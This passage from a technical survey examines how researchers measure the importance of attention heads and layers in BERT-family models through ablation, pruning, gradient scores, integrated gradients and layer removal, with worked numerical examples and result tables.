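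None of the losses were significant at the 1 percent level, and Michel and colleagues concluded that one head is enough for most layers of the models they tested. The lack of significance doesn't show that one head is enough for layers 8 and 9 of BERT, because the test may have been insensitive. Michel and colleagues specify only that it was a t-test. If it treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, only a loss of about 1.35 points or more would be significant. If it compared the two networks answer by answer, a loss of 0.96 points, or about 94 of the 9,815 answers, would be significant unless more than about 1,300 answers had changed.

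### When heads back each other up

Disabling one head may have no effect because another head supplies the same information. Suppose two heads, A and B, each add 2 to the margin by which a classifier prefers the correct label, and the rest of the network adds −1. The classifier is right if the margin is positive, and the loss for a margin *m* is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>).

| Heads working | Margin | Answer | Loss |
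|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Right | 0.05 |
| Only A | 1 | Right | 0.31 |
| Only B | 1 | Right | 0.31 |
| Neither | −1 | Wrong | 1.31 |

The answer stays right when either head is removed but becomes wrong when both are, so testing one head at a time by accuracy makes both look useless. The loss is more sensitive, but testing heads singly still understates their combined effect. Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.26, and the two increases sum to 0.53 before rounding, while removing both heads raises it by 1.26. If a later layer simply took the stronger of the two signals, removing a single head would not change the loss either.

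Only a joint ablation can reveal this kind of redundancy. BERT-base has too many combinations of heads to test them all (10,296 pairs alone), so researchers rank the heads and remove them in order. Michel and colleagues removed 10 percent of the heads at a time, starting with those that a gradient-based score ranked lowest, without retraining the network. They could remove about 40 percent of the heads, or 58, before accuracy fell noticeably on MNLI, about 50 percent on CoLA and MRPC, and about 60 percent on SST-2. Beyond these limits, performance dropped sharply.

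So the network can do without almost any single head, but not without most of them at once. Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in order of the measured effect of ablating each one alone, but this worked less well than the gradient order. That would be expected if heads compensate for one another, because each measured effect holds only while all the other heads are working.

Rogers and colleagues link this redundancy to the finding that heads in the same layer tend to have similar attention patterns. They also cite Clark and colleagues' suggestion that dropout is partly responsible. Dropout randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training, so having more than one head collect the same information may make the network more robust.

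Heads and feed-forward networks also seem to compensate for each other's removal. Prasanna and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked parts of fine-tuned BERT-base for as long as it kept at least 90 percent of its score. When they removed only heads, 22 percent of the heads remained, compared with 49 percent when they removed feed-forward networks as well. A head can therefore look dispensable while every feed-forward network is in place but become necessary once some of those networks are removed.

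A recent test on a relative of BERT fits this picture. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a 12-layer DeBERTa model fine-tuned to detect prompt injection, which means text written to make a language model disregard its instructions. Their influence score multiplies three quantities for head *h* of layer *k* on an input *x*:

$$S_{k,h}(x) = \Delta_{k,h}(x)\, C_{k,h}(x)\, \alpha_k(x)$$

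Here Δ is how far the head's output pushes directly towards the "injection" label, *C* is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share among all layers. On 30,000 prompts, the highest-scoring heads were mostly in layers 11 and 12 (10 and 11 in the paper, whose numbering starts at 0).

Bouger and colleagues then disabled six heads at a time. Disabling the six that ranked highest on correctly detected attacks lowered F1 by 0.014 from about 0.912. The model missed 257 more attacks but correctly cleared 50 more harmless prompts. Disabling the top six for harmless prompts lowered F1 by 0.009. They suggest that other parts of the network compensate, perhaps because it is larger than the task requires, but leave that hypothesis for later work.

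The ablation shows that these heads have some effect, but not that they matter more than other heads. Bouger and colleagues compared their score with two simpler rankings, one of which found six heads for harmless prompts whose removal reduced performance more (0.015). They didn't remove six random heads for comparison. High scores may also be concentrated near the output partly because Δ measures a head's direct effect on the label. If a head in layer 3 acts mainly by supplying information to later layers, its score captures little of that effect.

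### Which heads survive pruning

Prasanna and colleagues pruned heads and feed-forward networks together and looked for a pattern across layers in what survived. They fine-tuned five copies of BERT on each of nine GLUE tasks, with different random initial weights in each copy's output layer. The surviving heads tended to be in the lower and middle layers rather than the last layers, where attention changes most. The surviving feed-forward networks were mostly in the middle layers.

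Their ranking method makes this pattern harder to interpret. Before comparing heads across the network, they rescaled the scores in each layer so that their squares summed to 1. In a layer with 12 equally important heads, each head then scores 0.29. In a layer with one dominant head, that head scores almost 1 and the other 11 score almost 0. Pruning therefore removes most of the heads from the layer with one dominant head, even if that layer's attention matters just as much overall. When many heads survive in a layer, it may be because importance is spread across many of its heads.

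Which heads survived pruning also varied from seed to seed. Prasanna and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. If half of the heads survive, two copies agree about a given head 58 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agreement is this low apparently because most heads have similarly low scores at any stage of pruning, so small differences decide which ones are pruned.

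The choice of heads may still matter within one copy. The next table compares the parts that survived pruning with a random selection of the same size, and with a selection made up as far as possible of the parts the pruning discarded. The scores are average accuracies before any retraining.

| Task | Full network (%) | Survivors (%) | Random parts (%) | Mostly discarded parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
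| MNLI | 84 | 76 | 64 | 60 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83 | 69 | 63 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 84 | 69 | 62 |

The comparison favors the surviving parts because Prasanna and colleagues selected and tested them on the same validation examples. Scores for the random selections also varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 19 points. Still, the gaps are large enough to suggest that each fine-tuned copy relies on some parts more than others, though these parts differ from copy to copy. Fine-tuning the pruned networks a second time closed much of the gap.

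Prasanna and colleagues also checked whether the heads that survived with all five seeds were the ones that might have a linguistic function. They sorted these heads' attention maps into the five types described earlier. Survival was almost uncorrelated (0.015) with having heterogeneous maps, the type most likely to reflect linguistic relations. Block and vertical maps were considerably more common among the survivors than among all 144 heads.

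They ran the same classifier on pretrained BERT, a baseline missing from Kovaleva and colleagues' count of attention map types. The proportions of the five types changed little during fine-tuning.

### Keeping a head's average pattern

Since heads with such regular maps succeed, a head may matter for a fixed pattern, such as always attending to the next token, without needing to adapt to the input. None of the three ablations tests this directly. Uniform ablation removes the fixed pattern along with any attention that depends on the input, and mean ablation removes the current input's values.

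In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced a head's attention map with the average of its maps over many inputs. The token in position 5, for example, then attends to each position with the same weight in every input, but the head still applies those weights to the values of the current words. Because they always placed the final [SEP] at the end of the input and, for sentence pairs, the other [SEP] in the middle, attention to [SEP] could survive the averaging as attention to a fixed position.

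One study tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on six tasks. Replacing every attention map lowered scores by 8 percent on average and by at most 20 percent, relative to the original. Replacing half of the maps, chosen by a trained estimate of how little each head depended on the input, made almost no difference overall and raised some scores for BERT-base.

The table compares RoBERTa-base's scores with its original attention, with average maps, with identity maps (each token attends only to itself) and with every head set to zero. The last column gives the share of the drop in score from zeroing the heads that the average maps recover, calculated from the rounded scores.

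| Task | Original | Average map | Identity | Zero | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Named-entity recognition | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 91% |
| SST-2 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 64% |
| CoLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 40% |
| MNLI | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 25% |

For the two tasks that label every word, fixed average maps recover nearly everything that attention contributes. Neighboring words are good clues to whether a word is a noun or part of a name, and a map that always favors neighbors can capture that information. On MNLI, the average maps recover only about a quarter of the loss. Judging whether one sentence entails another depends on matching particular words across the pair, and the positions of those words vary between inputs.

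The average maps fit this explanation. In RoBERTa-base, about 90 percent of them gave more weight to the attending token or its neighbors, and about 40 percent put most of their weight on the special tokens. Averages computed on MNLI sentences worked about as well on the other tasks as averages from each task's own data, so the patterns seem to come from the heads rather than from a particular dataset.

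For these results, Hassid and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained only a classifier on top, which read the vectors of all tokens from every layer. This is why RoBERTa still reached 0.66 on MNLI without attention, which a classifier that read only [CLS] could not have done. They acknowledge that attention may work differently after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned BERT could depend more on the input, particularly in the upper layers, where its attention maps change most.

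In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer language model that generates text. Halfway through training, they took the 25 percent of heads whose attention maps varied least between inputs and replaced those maps with fixed averages. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, ended up only 0.77 percent higher. The selected heads were concentrated in the earlier layers and attended more broadly than the other heads there.

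With the same amount of training text, removing those same heads gave a higher perplexity than fixing their maps. Removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score worked better than either, and Li and colleagues concluded that low variation identifies heads whose weights can be fixed, not heads the model can do without. The model kept training after the replacement, so its other parts could adapt, unlike in an ablation of fine-tuned BERT. But the result shows how a lower layer can keep the same broad pattern on every input and still be useful.

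## Ranking layers by gradients

Ablating BERT-base's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 runs over the test data. Gradients can estimate the effect of removing every head at once, with about as much computation as a training step on each example. Many researchers therefore use gradient rankings of heads as a substitute for ablation. Whether this also works for layers depends on how they scale the scores and on how much probability the network assigns to its answers.

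### From a mask to a slope

Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a mask variable ξ:

$$\text{Attention}(x) = \sum_h \xi_h\, o_h(x)$$

Here *o<sub>h</sub>* is the output of head *h* after the output matrix. If every mask is 1, the network works as usual, and setting one mask to 0 is the same as zero ablation of that head. A head's gradient importance is the average size of the slope of the loss *L* with respect to its mask, measured with all masks at 1:

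$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|$$

The second form follows from the chain rule. A head scores high if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to changes in the direction of that output.

A Taylor expansion around ξ = 1 relates the slope to zero ablation. For some value *c* between 0 and 1,

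$$L(\xi_h = 0) - L(\xi_h = 1) = -\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1} + \frac{1}{2}\left.\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \xi_h^2}\right|_{\xi_h = c}$$

The left side is the exact effect of zeroing the head. Gradient importance keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, which depends on how much the loss curves between 1 and 0. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues derived the same estimate for image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016). They dropped the curvature term mainly because it requires a lot of computation.

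Curvature can matter a lot. In the earlier example of two heads that back each other up, each head adds 2 to the margin *m* by which the classifier prefers the correct label, and the rest of the network adds −1, so *m* is 3. The loss is ln(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), so its slope with respect to either head's mask is −2/(1 + *e*³), or about −0.09.

| Heads removed | Increase in loss estimated from slopes | Actual increase |
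|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| A and B | 0.19 | 1.26 |

The estimate is about a third of the actual effect for one head and less than a sixth for both. After A is removed, the size of B's slope rises from 0.09 to 0.54. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues for recomputing the scores after each head is pruned, because the old scores no longer describe the remaining network.

The absolute value in the formula, which Michel and colleagues found crucial, prevents examples on which a head helps from canceling those on which it hurts. Molchanov and colleagues point out that training drives the average slope towards zero, so a signed average would carry little information. If the slopes are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, the average absolute slope is about 0.8σ, so the score measures how much the head's effect varies between examples.

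As a result, the score cannot distinguish useful heads from harmful ones. A head that lowers the loss by 0.1 on half the examples and raises it by 0.1 on the other half scores the same as one that lowers it by 0.1 on all of them. The score also depends on a head's output rather than its attention pattern. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that a head that attends to one token and one that attends to many can get similar scores if their outputs are comparable.

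### Scores normalized within each layer

Michel and colleagues, following Molchanov and colleagues, rescaled their scores so that the squares in each layer sum to 1, as Prasanna and colleagues later did. This preserves the order of heads inside a layer but removes any difference in overall size between layers, as three invented layers of 12 heads show:

| Layer | Raw scores | Sum of raw scores | Normalized scores | Average normalized score |
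|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 heads at 0.10 | 1.20 | 12 at 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Q | 12 heads at 0.01 | 0.12 | 12 at 0.29 | 0.29 |
| R | 1 head at 0.10, 11 at 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 at 0.95, 11 at 0.09 | 0.17 |

Normalized scores like those Michel and colleagues used to guide pruning cannot show which layers matter most, because a layer's normalized average reflects only how evenly importance is spread over its heads. Layer P's raw scores are ten times layer Q's, but their normalized scores are identical. Layer R has a larger raw total than Q but a lower normalized average.

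Molchanov and colleagues normalized gradient scores within each layer because raw scores were unreliable for comparing feature maps (the image counterpart of a head's output) across layers. They removed each feature map from a network fine-tuned to recognize birds and compared the measured effects with the gradient scores. The rank correlation averaged 0.73 within a layer but was only 0.14 across all layers. Normalization raised the correlation across all layers to 0.73. *Is Smaller Always Faster?* (2022), a study of speech Transformers, also normalizes head scores within each layer, because the scores' size varies from layer to layer.

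The figure of 0.14 may be too pessimistic for BERT. Molchanov and colleagues averaged each score over the positions in a feature map. In their networks the maps shrink with depth, so the number of positions varied by layer, and this alone could distort a comparison across layers. BERT doesn't have this problem because every head in every layer outputs one vector per token.

A more direct way to score a layer is to give all its heads one shared mask. For each example, the slope with respect to that mask is the sum of the heads' signed slopes. Adding up the heads' separate importance scores can overstate the size of this slope because those scores ignore sign. Two heads with slopes of 0.03 and −0.03 add 0.06 to the sum of scores but nothing to the layer's slope.

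### Attention to [SEP] in pretrained BERT

In 2019, Clark and colleagues computed the size of the gradient of pretrained BERT's masked-word loss with respect to individual attention weights instead of masks. In each layer, they compared the gradients for attention to [SEP], to periods and commas, and to all other tokens. The gradients for [SEP] were very small from layer 5 upward, which is also where attention to [SEP] becomes high. Much of the heads' attention therefore goes where changing it has little effect on the prediction. Clark and colleagues took this as support for their view that heads attend to [SEP] when their function doesn't apply.

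Kobayashi and colleagues' way of writing a head's output shows what such a slope contains. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the slope of the loss with respect to the attention output for token *i*, and *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the transformed vector that token *j* supplies, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = f(x_j) \cdot g_i$$

The slope for [SEP] is small if its transformed vector is short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. In either case, extra weight on [SEP] barely changes the loss.

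But this slope measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay the same, whereas the weights in a row must sum to 1. Suppose the slope is 0.001 for [SEP] and 0.05 for "dogs". Adding 0.1 to the weight on [SEP] alone would change the loss by 0.0001, but moving 0.1 from [SEP] to "dogs" would change it by 0.0049, 49 times as much. Clark and colleagues concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] doesn't substantially change BERT's outputs, but this holds only if the weights on other tokens don't change. If fine-tuning moves attention from [SEP] to words, as Pande and colleagues' results suggest, the effect can be large.

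The test compares token types, so it doesn't rank layers. It also measures the slope per unit of weight without accounting for how much weight the head uses.

### Gradient sizes in pretrained RoBERTa

Tomihari and Sato compared layers by computing the gradient of the task loss with respect to the parameters of pretrained RoBERTa-base. They corrected for the number of parameters in each matrix and expressed each layer's total as a share of the sum over all 12 layers. The table gives some of these shares, with the image model ViT for comparison.

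| Model and task | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, RTE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 16.3% | 38.7% |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 15.5% | 42.1% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 8.7% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| ViT, flower species | 9.3% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 12.2% |

On RTE, layers 11 and 12 account for 55 percent of the total, and layer 12's share is about 17 times that of layer 1. The shares are similar for entailment, paraphrase and sentiment tasks, which suggests that they depend mostly on the network and little on the task.

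Tomihari and Sato trace the uneven gradients partly to where the network normalizes its vectors. RoBERTa, like BERT, normalizes after adding the residual connection, so the gradient passes through every normalization step on its way to the lower layers, and each step rescales it. If normalization comes before attention and the feed-forward network, the gradient also has a path that bypasses normalization. They compared the two designs in networks trained from scratch for 1,000 steps, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all parameters have equally large gradients and approaches 1 if a few have nearly all of the total. It was 0.94 with normalization after the residual connection and 0.88 with normalization before attention and the feed-forward network. Gradients can therefore be uneven even without long pretraining.

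A parameter gradient shows how quickly the loss would change if one adjusted the layer slightly, not what would happen if one removed it, so ranking layers by gradient does not rank them by causal importance. The gradient also depends on how the network's weights represent a function. For example, doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the head's output and mask score unchanged, but halves the gradient of the value matrix and doubles that of the output matrix.

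These gradients also do not by themselves explain why attention changes most in the upper layers, because Adam largely evens out differences in gradient size between layers during fine-tuning.

### Integrating the slope

The slope at a single point can miss an effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, but removing the input would reduce the output to 0. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. The resulting attributions always sum to the difference in output between the baseline and the actual input, a property they call completeness.

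Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied this idea to attention maps in fine-tuned BERT-base. (This is a separate paper from their study of how fine-tuning changes BERT-large.) They scaled all the attention maps *A* of one layer together, from 0 to their normal values, and computed for head *h*

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha \approx \frac{A_h}{m} \odot \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(\frac{k}{m}A\right)}{\partial A_h}$$

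α is the scaling factor, not an attention weight, *F* is the network's output (when ranking heads, the probability of the correct label), and ⊙ multiplies the two tables cell by cell. The calculation used *m* = 20 steps. The result is a table the same size as the attention map, in which each cell gives the credit assigned to one pair of tokens.

At the start of the path, no token attends to any other, which is equivalent to zero-ablating all the layer's heads. By completeness, the attributions of a layer's cells and heads therefore sum to the change in probability that this ablation would cause, apart from the approximation error from using 20 steps. That sum would be a sound score for ranking layers, though ablating the layer directly would give the same number with less computation. The method's main advantage is that it divides the effect among heads and pairs of tokens.

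Hao and colleagues defined a head's importance as the largest value in its attribution table, rather than the sum, and averaged this over 200 held-out examples. This favors heads with a few strong links over heads whose attribution is spread over many. A head with a total attribution of 0.20 spread evenly over 100 cells scores 0.002, while a head with a single cell of 0.05 scores 25 times as much. Because BERT's broad heads are mostly in the lower layers, a layer ranking based on these maxima would probably underrate those layers.

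Hao and colleagues pruned heads in order of this attribution score on MNLI, RTE, SST-2 and MRPC. This worked much better than ranking heads by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone, and about as well as ranking them by the mask gradient. Attribution and the mask gradient differed most clearly on MNLI with only 10 percent of the heads left (about 14), where accuracy was roughly 60 percent with attribution and 40 percent with the mask gradient. Random guessing would give about 33 percent. The accuracy ranking was at a disadvantage because it used 200 examples, so one changed answer shifts accuracy by half a point, and removing a single head rarely shifts it by much more.

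In another test, removing the two heads with the highest attribution from every layer at once caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while keeping only those two in each layer gave nearly 97 percent. The full network doesn't reach 97 percent on any of the four tasks, so the figure may be relative to its accuracy. Alternatively, selecting heads this way may have leaked the answers, since the attribution scores were based on the correct labels.

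The important heads were similar on MNLI, RTE and MRPC but different on SST-2. Hao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning acts on the same subset of heads for similar tasks. But their scores measure how much each head matters in the fine-tuned networks, not how much fine-tuning changed it, so the shared heads may have been equally useful before fine-tuning. MNLI, RTE and MRPC also all use sentence pairs, while SST-2 uses single sentences, so the input format could explain part of the similarity.

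Hao and colleagues report how far apart strongly linked tokens are in each layer, but they don't rank the layers. On MNLI, these links were fairly short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three. On SST-2, they grew steadily longer with depth. Hao and colleagues kept only links with attributions above 40 percent of the largest in the same layer, except in layer 12, where they didn't apply this threshold because nearly all links between [CLS] and other tokens had positive attributions. Setting a threshold relative to each layer's maximum, like normalizing within layers, removes the information needed to compare layers.

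One example also fits Clark and colleagues' account of [SEP]. In a fine-tuned head processing an MNLI pair labelled as a contradiction, [SEP] had large attention weights but little attribution. Links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the most attribution. Unlike Clark and colleagues' gradients, attribution takes the size of the weight into account, so its low value for [SEP] means that even a lot of attention contributed little here.

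### A small case from question answering

In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a report for a student seminar, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) followed token scores through the layers of BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. They used DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back from the output.

They describe one example in detail, the question "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", whose answer is "late 1990s". The separator tokens stood out in the first layers, followed by punctuation and then by words related to the question. "Beyonce" scored high up to layer 4, dropped from layer 5 and scored high again in the last layers. At the output, only the answer stood out.

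Arkhangelskaia and Dutta compare this sequence to human reasoning, but one question isn't enough to tell whether it is typical. They also had to rewrite DeepLIFT's backward pass for BERT, and the way this is done can affect the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. The example also has no scores for pretrained BERT, which would be needed to tell what fine-tuning contributed.

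### How confidence shrinks the slope

Comparing raw gradients before and after fine-tuning is misleading because the slope of the loss depends on how confident the network is. With two labels and margin *m*, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The second factor is the head's influence on the margin. The first depends only on the margin itself.

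| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Size of the loss slope per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin both early and late in fine-tuning, while the total margin grows from 0 to 5. Its gradient importance falls by a factor of 75, from 0.5 to about 0.007, although its contribution stays the same. With more than two labels, the slopes also shrink as the probability of the correct label approaches 1.

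Tomihari and Sato's results fit this account. They estimated the average curvature of the loss in RoBERTa-base, giving more weight to parameters with large gradients. On RTE, it was 52.6 before fine-tuning, 0.08 after fine-tuning with Adam, and about 1,140 after fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, which reduced the loss much more slowly on this task. Curvature, like slope, shrinks when a network becomes confident and correct. Confidence may not explain all of the difference, but a gap of several orders of magnitude makes comparisons of raw values unreliable.

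Confidence also affects which examples determine the score. If 90 of 100 examples have a margin of 5 and the network gets the other 10 wrong with a margin of −1, the average slope of the loss is 0.079 per unit of margin, and the 10 wrong examples supply 92 percent of it. A gradient ranking of a well-trained network can therefore mainly reflect the heads that affect its mistakes. The ranking may also differ between training examples, which the network has mostly learned, and validation examples.

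### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to take the slope of the margin rather than of the loss. The margin is a difference between logits, the scores that the output layer computes for each label before the softmax. Another is to express each layer's slope as a share of the total over all layers, as Tomihari and Sato did for parameter gradients. A third is to use integrated gradients, which are computed along the whole path from ablation to normal operation.

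The table applies them to an invented layer that adds 2 to the margin in two networks, one with a total margin of 1 and the other with a total margin of 5. The share calculation assumes that one other layer adds 1 to the margin.

| Measure of the layer's importance | Margin 1 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| Actual increase in loss when the layer is zeroed | 1.00 | 0.042 |
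| Slope of the margin | 2 | 2 |
| Share of the total slope | 67% | 67% |
| Integrated gradients of the probability | 0.46 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients of the margin | 2 | 2 |

Removing the layer actually raises the loss less in the confident network, so the small slope there isn't simply an error. But both the slope and the increase in loss would mislead someone who wants to know whether the network still relies on the layer to reach its answer.

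The slope of the margin avoids this, but it depends on the scale of the output. If fine-tuning doubled the weights of the output layer, every margin and every slope would double without changing any answer. Expressing each layer's slope as a share of the total removes that effect. It also cancels the confidence factor, which is the same for every layer on a given example. Across a whole dataset, the shares must be calculated for each example before averaging, or the uncertain examples will still dominate. However, because shares add up to 100 percent, a layer's share can fall simply because another layer has become more important.

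Integrated gradients of the margin solve the problem in this simple case, where each layer adds a fixed amount. The problem remains if the output is a probability, as in Hao and colleagues' head scores. In the table, the layer's score still falls by a factor of 11, because removing the layer barely changes the confident network's probability.

In real networks, integration can also add noise. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path in three image networks at the point where the logit had completed 90 percent of its rise. In Inception-v3, this point came an average of 28 percent of the way along the path. The rest of the path contributed only a tenth of the total change, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large in total magnitude as those from the first part. Their sum was small because large positive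 and negative values canceled out. Attributions from the first part alone identified more accurately which pixels affected the output.

If attention maps behave the same way, summing a layer's attributions would cancel most of this noise, but taking the largest cell, as Hao and colleagues do, could pick it up. Miglani and colleagues recommend checking how the output changes along the path before relying on the attributions.

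Each layer's share of the margin's slope, calculated for each example with one mask per layer, is probably the best of these measures for comparing BERT before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained network has no margin until someone trains an output layer on its frozen vectors, so its scores would show which layers support that classifier. The classifier may be far less accurate than the fine-tuned network.

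## Removing, freezing or restoring layers

Disabling parts of a fine-tuned network shows which parts it relies on, but not whether fine-tuning changed them. To find out which layers need to change, researchers have removed layers before fine-tuning, frozen them during it, or restored their pretrained parameters afterward.

| Intervention | The layer during fine-tuning | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | Absent | Can the network learn the task without this layer? |
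| Freezing | Keeps its pretrained parameters | Can the network learn the task with this layer unchanged? |
| Restoring | Trains normally, then gets its pretrained parameters back | Does the finished network need the change made here? |

Freezing and restoring both leave the layer in its pretrained state, but only freezing lets the other layers adjust to it. Let *G* be the layer or group of layers in question and *R* everything else, including the output layer. If 0 marks pretrained parameters and 1 marks fine-tuned ones, the training loss *L* satisfies

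$$\min_{\theta_R} L(\theta_G^0, \theta_R) \le L(\theta_G^0, \theta_R^1)$$

The left side is the best loss the network could reach with *G* frozen, and the right side is its loss after restoring *G*. The restored network is one that training with *G* frozen could have produced, so its loss can't be lower than the best of those. If restoring a layer does no harm, freezing it should do none either, provided that training goes well. But a layer can be safe to freeze even if restoring it severely damages the fine-tuned network.

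*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes a similar distinction for single heads. When researchers prune heads and hold the others fixed, they mostly find little connection between a head's importance and whether its pattern is interpretable. When the other heads can adapt, the heads that survive pruning tend to be interpretable. But if these heads change a lot, they no longer correspond one to one to the original heads, and the result may reveal little about the original network.

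### Dropping whole layers before fine-tuning

Sajjad and colleagues removed two, four or six of BERT-base's 12 layers in 2020 and fine-tuned what was left for three passes. These are the scores after removing layers from the top:

| Layers removed | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | STS-B | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 84.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 88.8 | 67.9 | 88.0 |
| Top 2 | 92.2 | 83.3 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 62.8 | 86.3 |
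| Top 4 | 90.6 | 82.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 67.9 | 79.4 |
| Top 6 | 90.3 | 81.1 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 65.0 | 80.2 |

Removing two layers lowered the average score by 1.3 points, removing four lowered it by 2.0 and removing six by 2.9. The two tasks with the smallest validation sets, RTE and MRPC, distort these averages. On RTE, the score fell 5 points (14 answers) with two layers removed but did not fall with four removed, and Sajjad and colleagues found that the 5-point drop was not statistically significant. MRPC accounts for 61 percent of the total drop at four layers. Without these two tasks, the average drops are 0.5, 1.1 and 1.9 points. BERT can therefore learn most of these tasks nearly as well without the layers whose attention normally changes most.

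Removing the bottom layers did the most damage in every model they tested, so they concluded that the lower layers are the most critical. Removing two middle layers, 6 and 7, lowered BERT's score by 0.97 points on average, less than removing 11 and 12 did, but it hurt XLNet badly. The best pair to remove was 9 and 11, which keeps the last layer.

The comparison between removing top and bottom layers is not quite even. When the top six layers are removed, layers 1 to 6 still receive the inputs they received in pretraining, and only the new classifier is affected, because it takes its input from layer 6 instead of layer 12. When the bottom six are removed, layer 7 receives the bare input vectors, which it never received in pretraining. The damage from removing lower layers therefore includes the effect of this mismatch. Longer fine-tuning may not repair it, since Sajjad and colleagues saw no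 benefit from training for more than three passes.

They also tried removing the layers that changed the [CLS] vector least, measured by the cosine similarity between its values before and after each layer. In BERT this selected layers 3 and 5, and with a looser threshold also 8 and 9. Removing them did not work well. A layer that barely changes [CLS] may still substantially change the vectors of other tokens, which [CLS] attends to in later layers.

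In another test, they fine-tuned all 12 layers, removed the top six and fine-tuned the remaining six again. On MNLI, QNLI, QQP and STS-B, the scores were 0.01 to 0.39 points lower than when they removed the layers before any fine-tuning, so training alongside the upper layers gave the lower six no lasting advantage.

### Removing only the attention

In 2020, Budhraja and colleagues isolated attention by zeroing every head in chosen layers of BERT-base while keeping the feed-forward networks. They then fine-tuned the model for ten passes through the training data. The last column shows averages calculated from their scores.

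| Layers without attention | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Top 3 | 82.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 88.7 |
| Bottom 3 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 89.4 |
| Top 6 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Bottom 6 | 79.3 | 90.2 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 87.0 |
| Middle 6 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Top 3 and bottom 3 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 88.3 |
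| Six odd-numbered layers | 82.0 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.2 | 88.7 |

Losing the top layers was not consistently better or worse than losing the bottom ones. Losing the bottom three did slightly less harm than losing the top three, and with six layers lost the averages were almost equal. The BERT scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

They concluded that the middle layers should be protected. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing attention from a block of middle layers did more harm than removing it from the same number of layers split between top and bottom. But removing a middle block leaves one long gap, while the split leaves two gaps half as long. Removing the middle six is 1.9 points worse on average than removing the top three and bottom three, but only 0.6 to 0.9 points worse than removing the bottom six or the top six, which also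 leaves a single gap. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the length of the gap. The good result from removing the odd-numbered layers fits this, although removing the even-numbered ones gave a lower average of 87.3.

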